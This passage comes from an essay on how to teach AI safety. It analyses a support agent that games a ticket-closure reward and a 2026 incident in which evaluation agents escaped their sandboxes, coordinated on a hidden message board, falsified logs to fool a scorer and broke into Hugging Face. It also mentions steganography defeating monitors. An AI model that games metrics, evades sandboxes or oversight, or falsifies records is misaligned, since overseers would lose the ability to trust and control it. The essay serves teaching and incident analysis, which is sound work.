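|---|---|---|
| Model | Why did the agent close unsolved tickets? | It earned one point per closure in training |
| Users | What did the 300 customers do next? | 90 wrote in again and 210 gave up |
| Organization | Why did nobody notice? | Marketing had the survey results, and an engineer had muted the alerts |
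| Industry and state | Why did closures seem a sensible target? | Competitors advertise their closure rates, and no regulator requires a better measure |

The table has an answer for each level, but students still need to work out how events at one level led to events at another. At the top, the executive copied a measure that competitors advertised, and the developers then turned it into a training signal.

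The effects also spread upwards from the agent to the company and its competitors. If the company receives 1,000 new tickets the next month and the agent closes those along with the 90 repeats, its total rises to 1,090, which the manager sees as a 9% improvement. The 210 customers who gave up don't affect the count, so none of the agent's failures lower it. The manager has an apparent reason to give the agent more work. If the company also advertises its figures, competitors will feel more pressure to adopt the same metric.

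Students should be careful not to describe the top level as an agent. Ray observes that the international system has no purposes and doesn't act, and the same is true of an industry. Students should rewrite "The industry chose closures" as a sentence about particular companies.

A ten-week course could start with this map with most of the arrows left out. Each week, students would learn enough to add one or two and say what evidence would support them. For the arrow from the company's metric to the agent's training, they could train a small simulated agent with two different rewards and compare the results. For the arrow from the agent's behaviour to the manager's beliefs, they could write a performance review of the agent using only the monthly closure counts, then read the tickets to see what they had missed.

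### Courses that separate the model from the system

Carnegie Mellon University has taught a course on machine learning in real products since 2019. The current version, *Machine Learning in Production / AI Engineering* (2026), covers how to build, deploy and maintain software that contains machine-learned models, including AI agents. Students turn a prototype model into a working system and run it for several weeks under heavy use. The course also deals extensively with responsible AI, including safety, security and fairness.

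One earlier edition of *Machine Learning in Production / AI Engineering* covered how to test the entire system and not just the model. Another edition covered how to design for wrong predictions and keep a product safe despite them. Both topics depend on separating what the model must do from what the whole product must do.

The support desk shows why the distinction is worth teaching. Suppose the company decides that at most 5 in 1,000 closures may be false and still undiscovered after a week. This is a requirement on the whole system. If *m* is the share of closures the agent gets wrong and *c* is the share of those that staff catch within a week, the company needs

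*m* × (1 − *c*) ≤ 0.005

If staff catch 90% of the errors, the agent may get up to 5% of closures wrong. If they catch only half, the limit is 1%. An engineer therefore can't set a requirement for the model without knowing how the company works.

The University of York takes a similar approach from safety engineering. Its *MSc module dedicated to safety assurance to start in April* (2023) lists six sessions on robots and autonomous systems. After an introduction, they cover software and the verification of machine learning, whole systems in complex environments, machine learning within autonomous systems, human factors, and the acceptance of risk. The sessions move roughly from the model outwards, returning once to machine learning.

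A current short course at the University of York covers topics including reinforcement learning, safety cases, teamwork between humans and AI, and law. Students spend three days on campus and work in groups to apply what they have learned to case studies. These exercises are a good place to connect the system and agent levels. However, according to the university's *Short courses in systems safety engineering*, the assessment is compulsory only for students who want the module to count towards a degree, so other students don't have to show that they can connect the levels.

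York also has a doctoral centre in safe AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* describes it as building on two of the university's methods, AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for whole autonomous systems in complex environments. Some students will work temporarily at regulators or policy bodies, which should give them direct experience of the highest level.

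CMU's course follows a product from prototype to operation, and York's courses follow the work of assuring an autonomous system. Neither university organizes its teaching entirely by levels. Both could supply good material for the lower levels, but an instructor would have to add most of the links to industry and the state.

### The argument for levels and some hard cases

The case for this design rests on four premises:

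- Each question has a home level.
- The levels are nested.
- An instructor can teach the links between them.
- Knowing the level tells a student which vocabulary to use.

The support desk fits all four fairly well, but other cases don't.

Suppose customers start using AI agents that resubmit a ticket one minute after anyone closes it without a fix. The company's agent immediately closes it again, so one unsolved ticket can produce 1,440 closures a day. Each agent does what its owner set it up to do, but no one owns both agents. The question of why traffic rose so sharply therefore does not clearly belong to any of the four levels.

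International relations had a similar gap. Ray quotes John Vasquez's objection that Waltz and Singer left out the pair of states, which had turned out to be the most important level. An AI safety instructor could likewise add a level for interactions between agents. Students should draw each interaction as an arrow from the agent that acts to the agent it affects, since Ray warns that studies of pairs often obscure who did what to whom. With 100 agents, 9,900 arrows would be possible, so students would have to look for patterns instead of drawing them all.

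Adding a level solves the problem, but it also weakens the claim that each question belongs to a level, because the class can always add one to fit. *Levels* (Onuf, 1995) describes how such schemes had multiplied in international relations, so that scholars had to choose a scheme before they could choose a level. Students should know that the course's four levels were chosen for convenience.

Nesting fails when an agent's actions reach other organizations. Suppose the support agent can send instructions to an outside courier, and to close tickets it cancels 50 deliveries that customers still wanted. The courier's staff carry out the cancellations, although they aren't part of the support company. If the company rents the model from a developer, the model is also part of two organizations.

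Leveson's paired hierarchies can include the developer, and a second column on the map can include the courier. Real industries may not fit a hierarchy so neatly. In shipping, Rasmussen found that owners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and that the two cooperated without keeping legislators properly informed. Students who take nesting literally will look for someone above the agent who could have stopped it, and may not notice that the courier could have queried the cancellations.

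Investigators may also disagree about which level caused a failure. Suppose a programmer blames the agent's reward for the 300 lost tickets and a safety engineer blames the muted alerts. A better reward would have prevented all 300 losses, and working alerts would have prevented 240. These add up to 540, more than the total losses, so investigators can't use them to calculate what percentage the model or the company caused. Ray reports that researchers can compare causes at different levels statistically, but this requires many cases and a class often has only one.

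Students can still ask what each repair would prevent, what it would cost and how long it would last. Rasmussen gives the safety engineer some support on the last question, arguing that when pressure to save money has weakened an organization's defences, removing one root cause will probably only delay the accident until another cause sets it off.

In the same dispute, the premise about vocabulary holds for words such as "control" and "failure", which change meaning between the two views, so knowing the level helps students understand them. Gebhard, in *One World, Many Actors*, a chapter on levels in international relations, adds that an analyst's perspective determines what information to gather. So a student who decides too early that the 300 tickets are a failure of the model may collect training data and never ask about the alerts. Singer noted that people tend to overrate the importance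 of whatever they are focusing on. It is safer to assign levels to questions than to incidents, since one incident usually raises questions at several levels.

How well an instructor can teach a link depends partly on how quickly its effects appear. Students can change a simulated agent's reward and see the result in an afternoon. Changes at higher levels take much longer. Rasmussen observed that management changes more slowly than technology, and law more slowly still. Regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules. Weidinger and colleagues add that some systemic effects may be unknown until a system is in use, so researchers have to start with forecasts or comparable technologies. An instructor can teach these links too, but students should mark them as less certain.

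### When levels turn into modules

The main objection is that levels can become separate modules, with a week on models, a week on users and so on. This has happened in economics. According to Ray, Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook had separate sections on microeconomics (individual decisions and markets) and macroeconomics (whole economies), and neither covered the other's problems. Another textbook author acknowledged in 1990 that students could easily think the two were entirely distinct fields.

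In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, and many economists became dissatisfied with the standard macroeconomic models, which couldn't explain why. One influential school then tried to base all of macroeconomics on microeconomics. A similar approach probably wouldn't suit AI safety, because neither the system-level view nor the agent-level view is the foundation of the other.

Universities also make it easy to teach the levels separately. Rasmussen thought his vertical studies fitted poorly with academic life, where people get promoted by publishing in the journals of one discipline, preferably as sole author. If each department sends a lecturer to teach its own level, the lecturers have little reason to learn what the others are teaching.

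Defenders of the design can answer that students should learn the links and be examined on them. An instructor can check whether a course teaches the links by imagining two of its weeks swapped. If neither week would need rewriting, the two are probably separate modules. In the support desk course, the class on the manager's beliefs would make little sense before students knew how the agent inflates the closure count. Nobody seems to have compared a course like this with a modular one. The best support for the design is indirect and comes from the medical experiments on teaching causal links.

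For the exam, students could analyse a case they haven't seen. Suppose a hospital's booking agent earns points for every appointment it fills, and the hospital decides to base department heads' bonuses on the number of appointments filled. Students would explain what will probably change at each of the four levels and how one change leads to another. The examiner could give one mark for each level and three for each sound link. Describing all four levels correctly without linking them would earn four marks, and describing only two levels with a sound link in each direction would earn eight.

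As in the inference test, the examiner should include a decoy. Here it could be a false link for students to find, such as a claim that the bonuses will make the agent's software run faster.

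## Courses built around incidents

In an incident-based course, students read about a real incident, try to explain it with what they already know, and learn a new concept when they can't fully explain it. A course on levels of analysis instead teaches the levels first and then gives students a case to place on them.

A course built around incidents introduces an incident before the concepts that explain it, rather than using it to illustrate concepts already taught. If an instructor defines specification gaming on Monday and shows a news story about it on Wednesday, students already know what to look for in the story. If they read the story on Monday before learning the term, some will blame the software and others the company, and neither group will be able to explain everything that happened. An instructor who uses an incident as an illustration can replace it with another, but removing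 it from an incident-based course would leave that week without a subject.

### The AI Incident Database in class

The AI Incident Database, inspired by an American database of aviation accidents, is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) tests a class activity based on the database, which then held just over 400 incidents.

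The 80-minute activity took place in the first class of a graduate elective on the social and ethical side of AI, for students who had already taken a machine-learning course. Each student looked through ten incidents on an assigned page of the database, so that the class didn't read only the newest ones, and chose one. The student then noted who published the story, where people were using the AI, what went wrong, who was partly responsible, who might have suffered harm, and what anyone had done about it. Next, teams of four searched for a recent incident that the database lacked and submitted a report on it. The class ended with a discussion of the database's gaps. Students filled in one questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it.

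Thirty-six students answered at least one questionnaire and 30 answered both. Two-thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest reported no change. In both questionnaires, students chose the value they thought most urgent in real uses of AI. Fairness and safety were the most common choices at first. Afterwards, more students chose safety or accountability and governance, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

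Feffer and colleagues suspect that the choice of incidents caused this shift, because the database contained many car accidents and other malfunctions, and most of those responsible had faced no serious consequences. If so, which ten incidents an instructor picks will partly determine what students conclude.

Another result gives some reason to teach concepts before incidents. After the activity, five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability and governance, compared with one of the other 20. The groups are very small and may have differed in other ways, but students may need some system-level vocabulary before an incident makes them think about organizations.

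Feffer and colleagues make cautious claims. They studied one class at one university, without a control group. Two of them also taught the course, and they acknowledge that students may have wanted to support their instructors' research.

The study also didn't measure whether students could explain an incident. On the worksheet, students had to say who was responsible, but not why the model behaved as it did or why nobody stopped it sooner. A student could probably complete it for a self-driving car crash from the first few paragraphs of a news story. The worksheet would be closer to the translation test if students also had to say what the model had learned that could produce this behaviour, and who could have noticed earlier, given the information they had.

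### The break-in at Hugging Face

Studying one incident for longer gives students more to explain. The proposed three-part lesson below is based on a real event from July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and intended them to have no internet access and no contact with each other. The agents found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

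Students can work from three documents, all published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the technical report that OpenAI released with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The instructor should give students extracts that leave out how the agents got in, because the lesson's questions don't depend on it.

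### Part one: the agents

The class begins with the question of why the agents attacked a company unrelated to their task. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's internal services. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

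This differs from ordinary specification gaming because many agents kept going after they already had their flags, which they had worked out from public information about the test. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Students who have learned that agents pursue reward will need to refine this, because these agents acted on a mistaken belief about what would earn a reward.

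The accounts also differ on the motive. In its summary, OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should make answers harder to find, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, telling them how it worked might have removed the reason for the attack. Students can propose evidence that would settle the question, such as what the agents searched for first once they were inside.

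Next, students decide whether the agents were deceptive. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests. In the cases it saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Students could argue either way about whether a scorer counts as an overseer, but these cases don't prove that the agents were plotting against OpenAI's staff.

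Some agents recognized the attack as unethical and refused to take part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The reward alone can't explain these differences, so students also need to consider how the agents influenced each other.

### Part two: the company, using CAST

For the second part, students use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), Leveson's five-step method for investigating accidents with STAMP. Analysts using CAST start from a loss that has happened and ask why the controls didn't prevent it, whereas STPA is for finding losses that could happen.

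Students first collect the basic facts. They define the system, the losses, the hazard and the safety constraints, then list the events without blaming anyone. The main loss here is the security of Hugging Face's systems and private data. A reasonable hazard is "agents under evaluation can act on computers outside the evaluation". The timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
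|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym and see a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the internal service, and responders find that agents have taken it over, rebuild it and so wipe the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
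| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

In the second step, students draw the control structure. Researchers launch the agents and can stop them, security staff respond to alerts, and managers decide when evaluations may restart. Students should also mark where information didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations.

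There was also a gap between the two companies. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

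In the third step, students write down what each person or group in the structure was responsible for, what they did, and why it probably seemed right to them at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. In CAST, students start from that failure and ask why on-call staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons, but because ExploitGym is a hacking test, staff may have seen signs of hacking as expected behavior. To check this, an investigator would need to ask the staff and find out how many similar alerts had been harmless.

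In the fourth step, students look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, safety culture and changes over time. One team had seen message-board activity in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security problem, closed the hole and resumed work. OpenAI now says that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and may need alignment and security specialists to work together. The company seems to have had the same difficulty as a course with separate modules.

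The fifth step is to recommend changes, say who is responsible for each, and plan how to check that it works. OpenAI has already made one useful change. Responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Students might ask who will notice if busy staff start to dismiss alerts too easily.

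### Part three: the links

At this point, students have two accounts, each of which could seem like a complete explanation. In the third part, they describe the causal links between the two accounts and give evidence for each link.

According to the technical report, the agents that rebuilt the message board had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, which it says probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. If that is right, the slow response in May and June affected what the model learned. Wiping the board in July deleted the messages but didn't change the model. A student should therefore recommend testing the model as well as repairing the service before evaluations restart. This recommendation requires both the system-level and agent-level accounts,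 because the security staff had repaired the service and a description of the model's habits doesn't explain where it had the chance to learn them.

Another link concerns the number of agents. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers get. That sounds like enough to prevent a repeat. But suppose that 1 agent in 100 would break out under the test conditions and 1 in 10,000 under the customer conditions, and that OpenAI runs 20,000 agents independently. The chance that at least one breaks out is

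1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

or 86%. If that agent can post its method where the others will read it, one is enough. Students should conclude that better behaviour from each agent helps much less while the agents share a service, and that OpenAI needs to fix both.

The third link is harder to find because it requires comparing two documents. METR writes that ExploitGym's creators believe 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, but OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has answered correctly. If both figures are right, models must have correctly answered at least about 70 tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. This is possible because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag. The agents' habit of cheating could then have inflated the hacking scores that OpenAI uses to plan its safeguards. However, the creators' estimate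 may be too high, so a good answer would treat the inflation as a possibility to check.

An instructor can finish by asking whether the break-in would still have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June. A good answer is that stopping the run might not have prevented it, because the model had already been through much of the training that made it likely to do this, and OpenAI could have started the same test again a week later. Stopping would have helped most if someone had used the time to find out why the agents were talking to each other.

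### BlueDot Impact's lesson on the incident

At least one course already teaches the incident. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, an online course on how society should handle advanced AI, includes a lesson called "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". The lesson was online by late September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, and a conventional textbook could hardly have covered the incident that quickly.

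The outline names the lesson but doesn't describe its readings or tasks. The lesson comes at the end of the first of five units, after a lesson on competition and coordination and before the units on AI capabilities and loss of control. Students therefore learn about the incident before most of the concepts they would need to explain it, as in an incident-based course. But the rest of the course is organized by topic, and the lesson's title suggests that students discuss what people should do about the incident, which they could do without analysing how it happened.

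### Whether real events force students to use both views

Supporters of the design can argue that a real event makes students use both the system-level and agent-level views, since real events aren't divided by discipline. A student who asks why the agents cheated learns that many of their tasks had no solution, and then has to ask why OpenAI kept such tasks in the test. A student who asks why the sandbox failed learns that the agents cooperated, and then has to ask where they learned to do that.

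A real incident gives students links to find between the system-level and agent-level views, but the Hugging Face documents suggest that the assignment has to require students to look for them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a long, detailed account that is almost entirely about the agents, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response. The Axios story is about missed warnings. OpenAI's technical report covers both, but puts "Lessons for Security" and "Lessons for Alignment" in separate chapters. These are all competent accounts by people who knew the event well, so students are unlikely to do better without being asked.

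Real incidents give students better practice than invented ones in judging how strong a causal link is. An instructor who invents a case has to decide in advance how the agent and the company affected each other, and students can usually guess what she decided. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the links are still uncertain, including whether earlier training caused the new message board.

### Hindsight

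Students who know how an incident ended tend to think that the people involved should have seen it coming. The timeline above makes this worse because it lists only the warnings that mattered and leaves out everything else OpenAI's staff were dealing with. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in also calls for some caution, because during its investigation the company made its monitoring better at recognizing this type of behaviour. Students should ask how the earlier version would have performed.

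Instructors can limit hindsight more easily if they present the events in order and have students decide before learning what happened next. For example, the instructor could hand out ten alerts, nine of them invented and harmless, and ask each group which evaluation runs to stop. Each stopped run would carry a penalty, such as a lost day of research. After the groups decide, the instructor would reveal which alert was the one from 27 June. Groups that let it pass will probably be more careful about calling the on-call staff negligent.

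The class can also measure its own hindsight bias. Half the students read only about the June alert, half read the whole story, and everyone estimates how likely serious harm seemed on 27 June. If the students who read the whole story give much higher estimates, the instructor has good reason to return to the third step of CAST.

### Reports by the parties involved

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how people understood it. METR was more independent and took no payment, but it worked under OpenAI's conditions. METR discloses that OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, could remove non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of its wording choices, although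 it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the agents sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and it couldn't rule out that the agents had lied.

Students can treat these limits as part of the analysis. Before using a document, they could write down who produced it, what the writers could see, what they had agreed to leave out, and who might have wanted it written differently. They could then look for an account from the other party. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supports OpenAI's claim of no malicious intent, and it carries more weight because it comes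 from the victim.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This would be a more lasting remedy and would also give instructors better material.

### Incidents that need only one view

For some incidents, one of the two views is of little use. One of Feffer's students was surprised to learn from the database that Radio City Music Hall in New York had used facial recognition to keep lawyers out. The software presumably recognized the lawyers correctly, so studying the model would explain very little. The important questions are who chose the policy and who could overrule it.

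Cases like this suit the transfer test, and an instructor can also have students compare them with contrasting cases. Radio City would pair well with a case in which a shop's facial recognition system mistakes a customer for a known thief. The technology is the same, but in the shop case students have to ask why the model made the error and why the staff believed the result.

The Hugging Face incident itself includes two events that students can compare. In late June and early July, agents took over an internal service, used a message board, and caused an outage. A week later, agents using the rebuilt service broke into another company. The first event was a near miss, meaning it could have led to a serious loss but didn't. Students can list what the two events had in common and what had changed. Most of the agents' behaviour was the same, so the comparison directs attention to what OpenAI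 learned from the first event and what it overlooked.

Near misses are also useful for teaching because a class that studies only disasters may assume that every warning leads to disaster. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, many of which could be used for comparison.

### Gaps in what incidents teach

In an incident-based course, students learn concepts in the order the incidents require them. A class that starts with the Hugging Face incident would learn about agents that influence each other in the first week, but might not hear about safety cases until the last. Some concepts may never come up, and students won't know what they have missed.

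A concept checklist reduces gaps in what an incident-based course covers. Before term starts, the instructor lists the concepts that every student should learn and marks which incident introduces each. If no incident introduces a concept, the instructor can add a short lecture or another case.

| Concept | In the Hugging Face incident? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes, agents sought credit without doing the task as intended | Nothing |
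| Goal misgeneralization | Possibly, if agents carried cooperation over from training that allowed it | A simpler case with a known cause |
| Deceptive behaviour | In part, towards an automated scorer | A case in which a model misleads people |
| Hazard and control structure | Yes, through CAST | Practice on a second company |
| Defence in depth | Yes, several barriers depended on one shared service | Nothing |
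| Safety case | No | A written argument for restarting the evaluations |

The table also shows that an instructor can fill a gap without leaving the incident. Students could write the safety case that OpenAI's managers would have needed on 7 July, when they allowed evaluations to resume, and find out which of its claims nobody had tested. However, the checklist can't completely fix the order in which concepts come up. If a concept depends on one that students haven't learned yet, the instructor may have to explain that one in a lecture, and a course with many such lectures is no longer really built around incidents.

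The worst risks are a bigger gap, because there are no reports of an AI system permanently escaping human control or helping to cause a pandemic. A course limited to past incidents would leave out the events that many AI safety researchers most want to prevent. Near misses help a little. The Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", shows students some early steps that a worse event might share, such as agents gaining access that nobody gave them.

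Students can't learn from this incident how the later steps would go. The agents were pursuing a better score, OpenAI could still shut them down, and many of them stopped when their runs ended early on 12 July. To study agents that resist being shut down, students have to reason about events that haven't occurred and distinguish the steps that have evidence from those that are still guesses.

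## Courses built around risk pathways

In a risk-pathway course, students start with a harm that may never have happened, such as a long blackout caused by AI, and work out the steps that could lead to it. A risk pathway is a chain of these steps, together with the points where someone could break it. Leveson and Thomas give the engineering example of a tank that explodes. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit people nearby. Engineers could break this chain by keeping the tank dry, using thicker metal or moving people further away.

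An incident has already happened, so investigators can look for evidence of each step that led to it. A scenario is a story about one possible future. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. They can do this without tracing every step that caused the crisis. A risk category, such as "malicious use" in Hendrycks's textbook, is a label for a kind of harm, not an explanation of how it would come about.

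*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six pathways, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one, somebody uses a capable model to help make and release a dangerous biological agent, and many people die. Chin counts the model's capabilities as the hazard, although they also have good uses. STPA defines "hazard" differently, so students who use both methods need to distinguish the two meanings.

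### BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course

BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, has used risk pathways in its introductory course, AGI Strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The course is free and takes 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks. For each unit, students spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours in online discussion in groups of about eight.

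BlueDot used to teach the two views mostly in separate tracks. It started in 2022 with courses on alignment and had added courses on governance and biosecurity by late 2024. Students on the self-paced *AI Governance Course* spent weeks 4 to 6 on standards and regulation, non-proliferation, and international agreements.

In 2025, BlueDot announced a new set of courses, saying that OpenAI's o3 model had surprised even experts and that BlueDot's existing courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, whose preferred strategies ranged from central government control of AI to fully decentralized development. BlueDot chose defence in depth as its framework because it allows for some safeguards failing.

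AGI Strategy was one of the new courses, and BlueDot has since changed its third and fourth units.

| Unit | Until at least 7 June 2026 | By 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Map the threats, prioritize them, then study one of four options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics, critical infrastructure collapse | Loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, then a lesson that brings the arguments together |
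| 4 | Three layers of defence and an exercise called "Building defences" | Strategies for the move to AGI, including the technical challenge, pacing, alternatives and objections |

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence bit by bit as they hand more decisions to AI. The three layers were preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities, and withstanding harmful actions that get past the first two layers. BlueDot's 2025 plan had five layers, including one for detecting dangerous capabilities and one for helping society adapt.

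BlueDot doesn't seem to have explained why it later replaced this version. The reasons it gave in 2025 were for creating the course.

In the earlier version, students spent 55 minutes mapping threats and only 20 on "Building defences". The threat readings, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, covered dangers including AI-enabled coups and bioterrorism. In March 2026, the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* put "Building defences" at the end of the fourth unit, but by early April BlueDot had moved it ahead of the three layers. Students could then try to design defences before reading about the usual ones, as in an incident-based course.

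The later outline, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, has no optional pathways, so a whole group can discuss the same three pathways. But students may find it harder to connect a strategy to a pathway than to connect a barrier to one. For example, slowing down AI development could affect all three pathways at several steps, and a student can argue for it without saying which step it would disrupt.

AGI Strategy, the 25-hour course that BlueDot recommends as a starting point, covers both views. Students can then take separate courses in governance, technical safety or biosecurity, where they may get less practice at combining the two.

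An instructor can also teach risk pathways without organizing the course around them. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, covers threat models as one topic alongside evidence of misalignment, technical safety and policy.

### What three participants wrote

Three participants in BlueDot's courses have described what they gained, but they are unlikely to be typical. BlueDot Impact says in *Is the AGI Strategy Course Right for You* that it rejects more than half of applicants and looks for people who are already taking action.

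One participant who had learned the three layers wrote in *A Playbook for Securing AI* (2026) that the division between misuse and misalignment was "somewhat artificial", because a misused AI and a misaligned one could look identical from outside. That is a good reason to plan for both when protecting a power grid. But the difference matters a great deal earlier in the chain, since checking customers' identities might stop a criminal but wouldn't stop a model that had learned the wrong goal.

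The same account lists steganography, in which models hide messages to each other inside ordinary outputs, as a form of misalignment. It later lists having untrusted models monitor each other as a possible safeguard, but doesn't mention that steganography could defeat this monitoring. Although the account is a blog post and not an exam, it shows how someone can understand a learned behaviour and a safeguard separately without connecting them.

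Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, made more of a connection. He had previously argued for giving more decisions to AI because statistical predictions can be better than human judgement. The course led him to consider what happens when competition pushes people out of those decisions completely. His reading list includes older research on automation, such as a study in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. This research suggests that an AI system's good performance can make its human supervisors worse at catching its mistakes, which helps explain one step of the pathway. However, Collins chose the topic because it suited his background, so the course may be only partly responsible for the connection.

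A third participant, who took BlueDot's technical course and described it in *Technical AI Safety* (2025), produced a "full kill chain analysis" for gradual disempowerment. In military planning and computer security, a kill chain is the series of steps an attacker has to complete, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any of them.

Gradual disempowerment fits this exercise awkwardly because there may be no attacker. The participant describes people losing control through many decisions to delegate, each of which makes sense on its own. Students can still list the steps, but for each one they should ask why it seemed sensible to the person who took it. Chin similarly avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that somebody is making the threat.

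### STPA on the support desk

STPA is the closest engineering counterpart to a risk pathway, although analysts usually find many possible causes rather than a single chain of events. For the support desk, the first step identified the hazard that tickets are marked as solved while customers' problems continue. The second step produced a control structure in which the manager can pause the agent and the agent can close tickets.

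In the third step, analysts take each of these control actions and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four prompts for this.

| Prompt | The agent closes a ticket | The manager pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | Not relevant to this hazard | The manager lets the agent run while it is closing unsolved tickets |
| Done when it causes a hazard | The agent closes a ticket while the problem continues | The manager pauses the agent when nobody else can reopen tickets |
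| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent closes a ticket before the customer has tried the fix | The manager pauses the agent three weeks after complaints begin |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not relevant, because closing takes only a moment | The manager restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause |

Each entry names who acts and in what circumstances. Closing a ticket is usually safe, so "the agent closes a ticket" isn't specific enough. Analysts then turn each entry into a requirement, such as "the agent must not close a ticket before the customer has tried the fix".

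In the fourth step, analysts write scenarios that explain why a person or system might act unsafely. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller as forming beliefs from feedback and then choosing actions with a control algorithm, which can be a software rule or a person's way of deciding. The manager's way of deciding was reasonable, since nobody would pause an agent that was solving its tickets. But he wrongly believed the agent was solving them because he saw only closure counts, so the remedy is better feedback.

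The agent may instead have good information but have learned a bad rule. For example, it might be able to read a customer's second complaint but close the ticket anyway because training rewarded closures. An engineer who assumes that the agent, like the manager, needs better feedback will recommend a change that doesn't help.

Analysts also write scenarios in which a safe action has no effect. For example, the manager might pause the agent, but the pause only stops it from receiving new tickets, so it keeps closing the old ones.

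Beginners may find this step the hardest. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives helping new practitioners who get stuck as one goal of a more formal method. An AI safety instructor could give students a short list of agent-level causes, such as specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and deceptive behaviour, and have them ask whether each one could lead to each unsafe action in the table.

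### When one behaviour defeats three barriers

BlueDot's 2025 plan described its layers of defence as independent. Students can test this assumption on a small case. Suppose the support company adds three checks for false closures: software that scans the agent's notes, a clerk who reads them, and a weekly audit. Each check misses 10% of false closures, so if the checks are independent, only 0.1% get past all three.

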